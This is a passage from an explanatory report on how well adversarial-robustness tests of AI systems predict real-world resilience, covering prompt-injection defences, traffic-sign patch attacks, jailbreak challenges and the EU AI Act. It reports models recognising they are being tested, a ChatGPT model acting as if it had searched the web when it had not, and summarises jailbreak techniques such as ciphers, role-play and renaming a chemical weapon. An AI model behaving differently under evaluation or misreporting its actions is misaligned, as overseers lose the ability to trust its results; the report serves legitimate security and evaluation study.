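This is encouraging but weak evidence. An attacker who knows about Progent can still use the ordinary attacks, so the best adaptive attack should succeed at least 4.2% of the time. The handwritten attack succeeded less often, probably because it was not very good or because of chance. Narisetty and colleagues describe the result as one small data point and leave stronger, optimised attacks for later work.

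Ordinary code also did better in a larger test. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from models under nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in the application's code, which examined each response before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. However, a known secret is unusually easy for code to detect, and harmful medical advice would be much harder.

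Some defences that rely on recognising attacks have also held up in their inventors' own adaptive tests. *MINE* (2026), which removes suspicious passages from documents, limited an attacker with full knowledge of its method to an attack success rate of 4.8% on one dataset and 23.2% on another. *WARD* (2026) presents a guard model for web agents that was trained against an adaptive attacker and caught nearly all attacks aimed at the guard itself. But most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked good in their inventors' tests, so these results need confirmation from independent researchers who are trying to break the defences.

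An attack may also fail because of its own limitations rather than the strength of the defence. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to resist prompt injection, tested an adaptive attack that learns from a reward. In most configurations the reward stayed at zero throughout, so the attack had nothing to learn from. The paper therefore does not count the attack's failure as evidence of robustness, and it claims robustness only against static attacks. Kurakin and colleagues reduced this problem by giving their attacker partial credit, for example 0.4 points when the target called the right tool with the wrong details, so that near misses earned more than complete failures.

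Even a perfectly enforced set of rules may not stop an attack that needs only the actions the user's task requires. The rules also usually treat whatever the user types as trustworthy, so an attacker who tricks the user into pasting malicious text may get around them. And rules about actions do little to stop jailbreaks where the answer itself is harmful.

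## How well do test results predict resilience in deployment?

A test predicts resilience in deployment only as far as it resembles deployment, and the resemblance is often poor. The tester may have attacked the model alone when the product is a larger system, or given the attacker powers that real attackers lack. The developer may have changed the product since the test, or the model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. These differences can make a product look either weaker or stronger than it is.

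### Fooling a model and fooling a car

Printed patches can hide a stop sign from an image-recognition model. In the original papers, such attacks succeeded 51.6% of the time on average against models the attacker had no access to. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried them on four car models from leading US brands. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack method, substitute model and car, 28 had no effect, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The team's copies of the attacks worked about as well as the originals, or better, on the models used in the original papers, so poor copying doesn't explain the drop.

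One likely reason is that the software keeps a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. To hide a sign, an attacker therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, while a fake sign needs to be detected only once. Suppose the car gets 20 independent chances to detect a sign. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each chance succeeds overall only 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of the time. A fake sign that works 10% of the time at each chance succeeds 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, of the time. When Wang and colleagues rescored earlier hiding attacks to allow for this memory, the success rates of some fell from 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

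Although the average success rate was low, some attacks worked every time against one function of a commercial system. One of these had succeeded less than 20% of the time in its original paper, so tests on research models had understated the danger in that case.

Other parts of a car can also override a model that an attacker has fooled. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) attacked three driving programs in the CARLA simulator. Patches designed to stop the vehicle often worked across programs, but steering it off course was harder. Two of the programs ignore the model's steering if the planned path strays too far from the next GPS point on the route. *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, 2026), which also used CARLA, found that a patch worn by one pedestrian failed in all ten runs, though that result is still compatible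 with a true success rate of about 26%. Two pedestrians moving in coordination stopped the car in up to half of the runs.

When an attack fools one component, the rest of the system doesn't always compensate. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites one attack that made a detector miss over 70% of objects without affecting the complete driving system. It also cites an attack in which patches on the road surface made a car with a lane-centring system leave its lane before the driver could react.

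Online services have similar layers. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detection, where the first layers block mass attempts and only a few messages reach the deep-learning model behind them. The system also delays its decisions, so a spammer can't quickly learn which change worked. A test that let an attacker query that model directly would greatly overstate the risk.

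But a larger system also has more parts to attack. Owotogbe and colleagues note that failures can arise from interactions between components, and a test of the model alone would miss these. The practitioners they surveyed asked for coverage of external components and suppliers, one requirement that the research literature had not supplied. The email assistant from earlier sections might resist every planted email and still send private data to a stranger because its calendar tool returned another user's records.

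### What real attackers do

There is little evidence that anyone has attacked a real product with the tiny, calculated pixel changes that dominate research on image classifiers. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incidents involving adversarial examples or gradients. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real attacks, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In some cases the attackers were academics with no malicious purpose, and in others a real attacker could have reached the same goal more easily.

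To see what real attackers do, Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a security company's working detector of phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used tricks known for decades. The sample excluded pages that the detector confidently accepted as safe, and the cleverest attacks may have been among them.

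Real attackers also have less access than researchers usually assume. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who build AI systems. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders had the access needed for a white-box evasion attack, compared with 34.6% for a black-box one. Most systems allowed outsiders very few queries or an unlimited number. A limit between 100 and 1,000, the range that eight of 11 published black-box attacks needed, was reported by 4.8% of respondents. The survey predates today's agents, which read web pages and emails that anyone can write.

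The number of queries isn't a reliable measure of effort either. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, but the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winning team was the last. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of an algorithm.

Gradient attacks can still be useful in testing despite these findings. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that an attacker without gradients could make random changes to a file, keep the best ones and repeat, much as a gradient attack does. If so, gradients give testers a faster way to find weaknesses that an attacker might find by trial and error. How easily an attacker could do this depends on the product. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026)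 points out that outsiders usually can't query network intrusion detection systems at all.

Rando and colleagues describe resistance to tiny pixel changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. Failing a test of this resistance is therefore stronger evidence about deployment than passing it. A classifier that fails under tiny changes will also fail against an attacker who is allowed to make larger ones, but a classifier that passes may still misread a sign with a sticker on it.

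The mismatch is smaller for language models, because real users can type the same jailbreaks as testers. The two groups differ mainly in the time, feedback and number of attempts they have, which the previous two sections covered.

### Changes after the test

In Grosse and colleagues' survey, 48.1% of practitioners took a model from someone else and trained it further on their own data. The original developer's robustness results are for the model before this further training. Training on even harmless material can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, so the company that does the further training has to repeat the tests.

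A minor technical change can remove robustness without affecting ordinary accuracy. Companies often compress a model by rounding its parameters to make it faster and save memory. The earlier toy classifier outputs "stop sign" when m = b(10a − 4.7) + 0.3 is positive. For the image (0.50, 0.40), with changes of up to 0.07 per pixel, m never falls below 0.11, so no attack can succeed. If compression rounds 4.7 to 5, the classifier still labels the original image correctly, with m = 0.30, but the permitted image (0.43, 0.47) gives m = −0.03, and the classifier outputs "speed limit".

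Rando and colleagues point out that companies update closed models without announcing it, which leaves researchers unsure which version they tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during the life of one model than between one model and the next, though the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI was adjusting system prompts during this period, which may account for some of the variation.

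### When a model recognises a test

A model that can recognise a test might behave better during the test than afterwards. Williams and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-5.2 read complete conversations and classify each as a test or real use. They also checked the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested and about how someone would check or score its work.

| Source of conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight or scoring |
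|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Real conversations replayed | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for hidden goals | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| A public programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The copies seemed to rely mainly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". These figures show that GPT-5.2 could recognise the tests, but not how much its behaviour changed as a result. The tests were not attack suites, but a suite of blunt requests for bomb recipes is probably just as easy to recognise. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some alignment tests.

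The evidence on how evaluation awareness affects robustness scores is mixed. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 200 HarmBench requests to 35 open models. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when the prompt instead described the situation as real.

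Nayan and colleagues conclude that safety benchmarks overstate how safely models behave in deployment, but their averages don't support this. If models behaved well only for graders, they should have complied more often when told the situation was real, and on average they did not. A sentence of context can still change a score. Describing the request as hypothetical raised one small model's compliance by 30 percentage points. Frontier models may react differently, since most of the models tested were small and even the best was worse than people at recognising tests.

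Replaying real conversations makes tests much harder to recognise, as the table shows. Replay can't replace an attack suite, because serious attacks are rare in ordinary use. But testers could insert attacks into realistic conversations instead of sending them in isolation.

### Before and after

The best way to judge a test is to compare its result with what happened in deployment. Few developers publish both, and the cases below differ in what they measured.

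#### Anthropic's filters, 2024–2025

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that check both a user's messages and the model's answers. In a two-month test, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get past a prototype. To earn the full reward of $15,000, they needed a universal jailbreak, a single method that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions, so Anthropic built a less restrictive version. In an automated test of this version with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without the filters.

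Anthropic then invited the public to try to get past the filters on eight questions from 3 to 10 February 2025. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. For five days nobody succeeded on all eight questions, but four participants did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Their successful techniques included ciphers, role-play and replacing the name of a chemical weapon with "water".

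The two results are compatible. If we treat each hour as an independent attempt, zero successes in 3,000 hours is consistent with a true rate of up to one per 1,000 hours, at which we would expect three or four successes in the public test. The public also attacked a different version, and an automated grader immediately showed them whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to test the instructions in practice. The case shows that finding no universal jailbreak in a large, well-paid test didn't mean that none would appear. It can't show how often malicious users succeeded, because the participants were volunteers looking for a prize.

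Anthropic's later filters have also done well in tests. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got all eight target questions answered in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) credits testers from the UK and US governments, among others, and staff who helped monitor the filters in real use. A comparable figure for attacks in real use would show whether the improvement carried over.

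#### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues compared two ways of predicting how often a new ChatGPT model would misbehave. The first used a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, similar to a static suite. For the second, they took recent conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next answer.

One study examined 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a GPT-5-series release. Difficult prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in seven cases, about as well as chance, while replayed conversations did so in 12. A developer who saw fewer failures on the difficult prompts could therefore not assume that ordinary users would also see fewer.

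Replay did less well at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than the difficult prompts in six of nine categories, but more accurate than assuming no change in only 11 of 20. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the true rate was 35.2.

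Of the three cases, this is the most direct numerical comparison, but it covers ordinary use of ChatGPT, not deliberate attacks. It also excludes business customers and developers who connect their own software to the model. Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, though they had updated their method after that model's release.

#### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

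On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5, Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) reported that a security researcher had bypassed Fable 5's filters in under 48 hours and extracted instructions for cyberattacks and chemical processes. This shows that a determined expert could quickly defeat safeguards Anthropic had considered ready for release, but not that a robustness score was wrong, because Anthropic's launch figure measured how often the safeguards triggered, not how often attacks succeeded.

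Three cases this different are too few to calculate a general correlation between test scores and resilience in deployment. They are also a biased sample, because safeguards that fail are more likely to make the news than safeguards that work.

### What tests before release are good for

A test can be useful even if it doesn't predict the rate of successful attacks in deployment. Anthropic ran the same 10,000 prompts with and without its filters, so the fall in the success rate from 86% to 4.4% is good evidence that the filters stopped those kinds of attack. Rerunning a test suite on a new version can also show that it has lost a protection the old one had. These results hold for the attacks in the suite, but the GPT-5 forecasts show why they may not hold for other uses.

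Testing also helps developers block easy attacks, and the phishing data suggest that these make up much of what a real product faces. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a defence is worth having even if it works only against attackers with limited knowledge, because they are more common. In Anthropic's public test, only four of the 339 participants got through all eight questions.

Testing can also reveal new kinds of failure. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated review of replayed conversations would have exposed it before release. Outsiders can run a weaker version of this test. When the researchers used public conversations from 2023 and 2024 to predict which of two GPT-5 models would behave better, they were right in about 64% of comparisons.

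### What monitoring and incident reports add

Monitoring shows what people try, including attacks that no tester thought of. Each of the phishing pages that experts had to check in July 2022 could become a new test case. Monitoring also protects the product in a way that an attack suite doesn't measure. An attack may need 300 attempts to succeed, but the company might close the attacker's account after 20. Anthropic notes that outside its public test, it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger the filters, and it could update the filters when it finds a weakness. The new Fable 5 classifier that Poireault reported was such an update.

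When developers measure misbehaviour in the same way before and after release, they can also find out why a forecast was wrong. Williams and colleagues took real GPT-5.4 conversations and had the same model generate the last answer again. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any large difference from the real rate of misbehaviour had to come from the test environment. The test environment explained most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect test environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

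Incident reports can prove that an attack works against the complete product, including its filters and tools. But they rarely include the number of failed attempts, so readers can't calculate an attack success rate from them. They also cover only attacks that someone noticed and chose to report, so a product with no reported incidents may be secure, or it may have few users or poor monitoring.

Monitoring also misses some attacks. A skilful attack may look like ordinary use, privacy rules prevent developers from reviewing some conversations, and developers can't observe a model that people run on their own computers. Monitoring also detects an attack only after someone has tried it on the real product. A company can usually recover from a leaked system prompt, but if a single successful jailbreak could help someone build a weapon, detecting it afterwards may be too late to prevent harm.

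## Which laws and commitments call for robustness evidence, and who checks it?

Most of the tests described so far are voluntary. Starting in December 2027, the EU AI Act will require robustness evidence for high-risk AI systems. The provider, meaning the person or body that markets the system or puts it into service under its own name, must produce this evidence. For most high-risk systems, nobody outside the provider has to look at it before the system goes on sale.

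### What Article 15 requires

The main rules are in the five paragraphs of Article 15, which the 2026 amendments left unchanged. The European Commission's *Article 15* page has the full text.

Paragraph 1 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's lifecycle. The Act sets no numerical thresholds, but paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring the appropriate levels. Under paragraph 3, the provider must state the system's accuracy and the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires those instructions to include information about robustness and cybersecurity as well, according to *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024).

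Paragraph 4, which deals with accidents, requires a high-risk system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Backups and fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. If the system keeps learning after it goes on sale, the provider must also deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if a recruitment tool learns only from the people it recommended, its mistaken rejections might never be detected.

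Paragraph 5 requires the system to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that "model flaws" has no established meaning in machine learning. They also propose a test for whether a weakness is specific to AI, which is whether it would disappear if fixed rules written by people replaced the model. For example, a sentence planted in a supporting document might change the output of the software from the first section that assesses whether an asylum seeker's account is plausible. That weakness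 would probably disappear with the model, so it is AI-specific. A stolen administrator's password would work just as well against fixed rules, so that weakness is not AI-specific.

Article 15 doesn't mention attack suites, threat models or attack success rates. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness standards under the Act, concludes that the provisions are still not specific enough.

### Accidents and attacks under different names

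Researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both accidents and attacks. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as separating the two, so that robustness covers unintentional causes and cybersecurity covers deliberate ones. On this reading, a provider's results from tests with fog and sensor noise are evidence under paragraph 4, while its attack success rates are evidence under paragraph 5.

Article 15 of the AI Act separates robustness, which concerns accidental causes, from cybersecurity, which concerns attacks. Critics call this division artificial. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines cybersecurity broadly enough to include both, yet the AI Act treats a certificate under that older law as proof of compliance with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. The EU's ethics guidelines of 2019 and the Commission's white paper of 2020 both put resistance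 to attack under robustness. The Commission moved it to cybersecurity in its first draft of the Act in 2021, but Recital 27 of the final Act still uses the older meaning of robustness.

Lawyers don't all draw the line between robustness and cybersecurity in the same place. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes robustness under Article 15 as a system's ability to keep working as intended when users or third parties deliberately try to get around its safeguards, which Nolte and colleagues call cybersecurity.

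Whether a problem is classed as an accident or an attack can affect how much the provider has to do. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues infer that the standard for attacks is slightly lower, and suggest this may be because providers have more control over faults than over attackers. Paragraph 4, which covers accidents, also requires organisational measures such as staff procedures, while paragraph 5, which covers attacks, mentions only technical solutions.

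Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks under cybersecurity, but a caseworker who jailbreaks the asylum software has permission to use it, so she may not be an "unauthorised third party". A careful provider would test for such jailbreaks anyway, because the Act's risk-management rules separately cover reasonably foreseeable misuse.

The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, a law on the security of digital products, provides a second shortcut. A high-risk system that meets certain conditions in that law counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The 2026 amendments restated this rule in the AI Act as Article 42(3) to make it easier to find (the text is on EUR-Lex). The shortcut applies only to requirements that the product's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act covers, so a declaration that dealt only with encryption and software updates would not excuse a provider from testing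 for adversarial examples.

Nolte and colleagues note that Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to whole systems, while most researchers test models. They read the Act as requiring providers to assess each component and then combine the results. This is a sensible minimum, though they acknowledge that the ways components depend on each other also need attention.

### From a test result to a CE marking

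The first evidence comes from testing under Article 9, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 9* page. Providers must test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance and that suit its purpose. The provider chooses the threshold, which resembles the acceptance criterion of a release gate. For the asylum software, the provider might require 95% confidence that a planted sentence changes the assessment less than 1% of the time. About 300 independent attacks would all have to fail to meet that threshold, by the calculation in an earlier section.

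Article 9 requires tests to ensure that the system complies with the Act's other technical requirements, including resistance to attack. It doesn't mention adversarial testing, but a provider probably couldn't show that resistance without attacking the system. The article allows some risk to remain if that risk is acceptable.

The provider records the tests in the technical documentation, which must demonstrate compliance and whose contents are covered in the next section. It then completes a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements. Next, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for that claim, and adds the CE marking, which indicates that the system meets the applicable EU rules.

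A provider that builds on someone else's model may need help with the tests. As amended, Article 25 requires the provider to agree in writing with the model's supplier on the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools and components, other than general-purpose models, are exempt.

After the sale, the provider must collect and review experience with the system to see whether it needs fixing. The technical documentation includes the plan for this monitoring, and the Commission must publish guidance on the plan, with a template, by 2 September 2027. The provider must also report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental-rights law, according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of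 the Act. A successful attack that causes no such harm doesn't count as a serious incident, so the authorities may never learn of it.

### Who assesses the system

Some assessments need a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for the task. The table shows who assesses what and from what date.

| System | Who assesses it before release | Rules apply from |
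|---|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as recruitment, credit scoring and asylum | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Listed biometric uses, such as picking faces out of a crowd | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | 2 December 2027 |
| Products such as medical devices and toys | Whoever the law for that product requires | 2 August 2028 |
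| Cars, aircraft and machinery | Whoever the law for that product requires; Article 15 doesn't apply directly | When the separate law for each product says so |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | The developer; no outside approval needed | 2 August 2025 |

A provider that assesses its own system follows Annex VI of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces as *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its own technical documentation, and checks that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation. No outsider repeats the tests, and the first outside check may come later, from the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products already on sale.

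According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a biometrics provider that has fully applied harmonised standards may either assess its system itself or use a notified body. Harmonised standards are European standards that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, and following them gives a provider a presumption of compliance. A provider must use a notified body if it has applied a standard only in part, or if there are no standards or common specifications to apply. If a biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities needs an outside assessment, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

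Two systems at the same border agency can therefore get very different scrutiny. Software that identifies travellers from live camera feeds may need an outside assessment, while the provider of the asylum software assesses its own product, even though manipulated output from that software could send someone back to danger.

A notified body reviews the quality management system and the technical documentation. Annex VII lets it demand more evidence or further tests, and it must run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it. It can get access to the model's parameters only when other means have proved insufficient, so white-box attacks by assessors will probably be rare. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) suggests checking, among other things, whether the provider stress-tested the system with unusual cases and deliberately broke components in a realistic environment.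 An assessor could do much of this checking by reading records.

Providers know their own systems best, and requiring outside assessment would help little if there were too few qualified notified bodies. But Nasr and colleagues' attacks on published defences showed that developers' own tests can greatly overstate robustness. Notified bodies can have conflicts of interest too, because providers pay them and can usually choose which one to use. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, after considering how well self-assessment works and how much capacity notified bodies have.

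Under the amended Article 43(3), the assessment that a regulated product already needs must also cover Article 15. If the product's own law lets a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards, the manufacturer may do so only if it also applies standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's technical requirements. Notified bodies that already assess these products may also assess the AI, subject to conditions, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

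Separate laws cover cars and aircraft, so Article 15 doesn't directly cover the road-sign attacks in earlier sections. The amendments moved machinery into the same group, and the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### When a change requires a new assessment

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment are not substantial modifications.

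Suppose the provider of the asylum software compresses its model to save memory. Accuracy may stay the same while resistance to attack disappears, as in the earlier toy example. If the original assessment didn't allow for the compression and the system no longer meets Article 15, the change is substantial. The provider can only find this out by rerunning its attacks, so a regression suite also helps decide whether a change is legally substantial.

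Updates by a supplier are harder to classify. The supplier of the underlying language model may replace it with a new version while the provider changes nothing. The legal definition refers to a change to the system but doesn't specify who must make it, so such an update could well count. The provider's written agreement with the supplier should therefore require notice of updates.

A new attack is not a modification, even if it succeeds every time, so the provider doesn't need a new assessment. But the provider's monitoring should pick up the attack, and Article 9 requires the provider to keep its risk management up to date.

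### Why the EU postponed the rules

These rules were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Parliament voted for the text on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the regulation took effect on 27 July.

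Its recitals give three reasons for the delay: standards and guidance were late, many national authorities were not ready, and keeping the original date would have raised costs without good reason. The Commission had asked for the standards by 30 April 2025, but the cybersecurity standard was still a draft in May 2026. The late standards were a serious problem for biometrics, because a provider without a standard to apply needs a notified body, and governments were also behind in setting up the system for assessments.

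This argument is weaker for the other listed uses, because their providers assess their own compliance whether or not a standard exists. They could have started testing against Article 15 without a standard, though they would have been less certain what would satisfy an authority. Nolte and colleagues also warn that standards can be hard to keep current with the technology, so waiting for them may not settle what counts as enough testing.

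The delay also affects the people these systems judge. For example, Article 15 will not protect a job applicant whom a manipulated recruitment tool rejects in early 2027. The exemption for older systems extends this effect well beyond the new dates. A provider that lawfully sells even one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

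This exemption gives providers a reason to leave security weaknesses in place. Attacks improve while the exempt design stays the same, but a provider that redesigns its system to resist them may take on the expense of complying with all the rules for high-risk systems.

### General-purpose models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, and provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". Models with systemic risk are those capable enough to have a significant effect on matters such as public health, security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes such a risk if training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

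Providers of high-risk systems must complete a conformity assessment, although the law doesn't mention adversarial testing. Developers of the most capable models must test them adversarially but need no certificate before release. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can investigate after release. Nolte and colleagues also find no requirement that these models withstand accidents such as noisy or shifted data.

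Developers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show how they comply. The code calls for safeguards that withstand jailbreaks and, in most cases, for evaluations by independent outsiders. A separate security commitment covers model theft. According to Regulation 2026/1744, codes like this have limited legal effect and, unlike harmonised standards, don't create a presumption of conformity. The Commission must publish its view of whether such codes are adequate.

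If a company builds the asylum software on one of these models, both sets of rules apply. The model's developer may have tested thoroughly for help with weapons and hacking without testing how the model responds to a sentence planted in an asylum file, so the company can't use those results in place of its own.

### A ban that already depends on safeguards

The same regulation introduced a ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban isn't limited to high-risk systems. It covers systems built for this purpose. It also covers any system for which such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, if the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

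According to the recitals, adequate safeguards match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. The provider of an ordinary image generator therefore has a strong reason to test for jailbreaks and keep the results. The law sets no maximum success rate for these attacks. Red-teaming for child sexual abuse material is permitted only where national law provides a defence for it.

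### Commitments outside EU law

In the United States, the recent federal commitments are voluntary. Six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so auditors may be in place before they have common standards to apply. Auditors reviewing internal controls could also confirm that a company had run the tests its policy required without rerunning any of those tests themselves.

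Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. But the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

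In its AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, NIST asks organisations to evaluate and document the security and resilience of their AI systems. The framework is voluntary, and NIST doesn't check whether anyone follows it. A customer can make it binding on a supplier by writing it into their contract, but would then have to decide which test results to accept.

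## What must the evidence contain to support a claim of robustness?

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to show that those systems resist attack, but it leaves most of the detail to technical standards. The standard on attacks, prEN 18282, is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC, a partnership of two European standards bodies, circulated it for comment in May 2026.

### The draft standard on attacks

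prEN 18282 covers the same five AI-specific problems as Article 15, from data poisoning to model flaws. For each, it has sections on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control an attack. The drafters leave ordinary computer security, such as protecting a server, to other standards. They wrote the draft for high-risk systems, but other providers can use it too.

The draft's definitions affect what a provider has to test. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small change that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. A passport morph usually changes a photograph too much to fit that definition, but it does fit the definition of model evasion, which covers any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. A provider that tested a face matcher only with tiny pixel changes would therefore have covered only part of what the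 draft describes.

The drafters disclaim any guarantee against all attacks and accept that some techniques are immature or unavailable for some systems. If a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. For example, a company that rents a language model through an interface can't run white-box attacks on it, but it could run more black-box attacks. A reviewer would have to judge whether the original technique was unattainable or just expensive.

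Clause 11 sets out the testing requirements. CEN-CENELEC sells the full text, but the contents list is free, and the German edition has the same headings for this clause. After some general requirements, they are:

- life cycle triggers
- types of cybersecurity testing
- poisoning resistance testing
- adversarial testing, with sections on choosing relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and assumptions about what the attacker knows
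- confidentiality testing
- model or algorithm exploitation testing
- composite and red-team testing
- acceptance criteria

The whole clause is about four pages long. The section on acceptance criteria shares a page with several other headings, so it can hardly contain numerical limits for every kind of high-risk system. It more likely describes how providers can set their own limits. Clause 12 covers how to document the circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and tests.

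In June 2026, the draft was at the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies and others can comment, and CEN-CENELEC planned to publish the final version on 12 January 2027. The EU would still have to cite it in the Official Journal before it counted as a harmonised standard. The first such citation for high-risk AI came in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. But that standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises and checks its work. Another planned standard, the AI trustworthiness framework, covers robustness against accidents.

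People outside the standards bodies can see little of this work. *Lost in Vagueness*, the November 2025 paper on robustness standards, notes that copyright keeps standards from being freely available, so researchers often use their own definitions. On 27 November, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Otherwise, an asylum seeker's lawyer may have to buy a standard to find out what tests the software had to pass.

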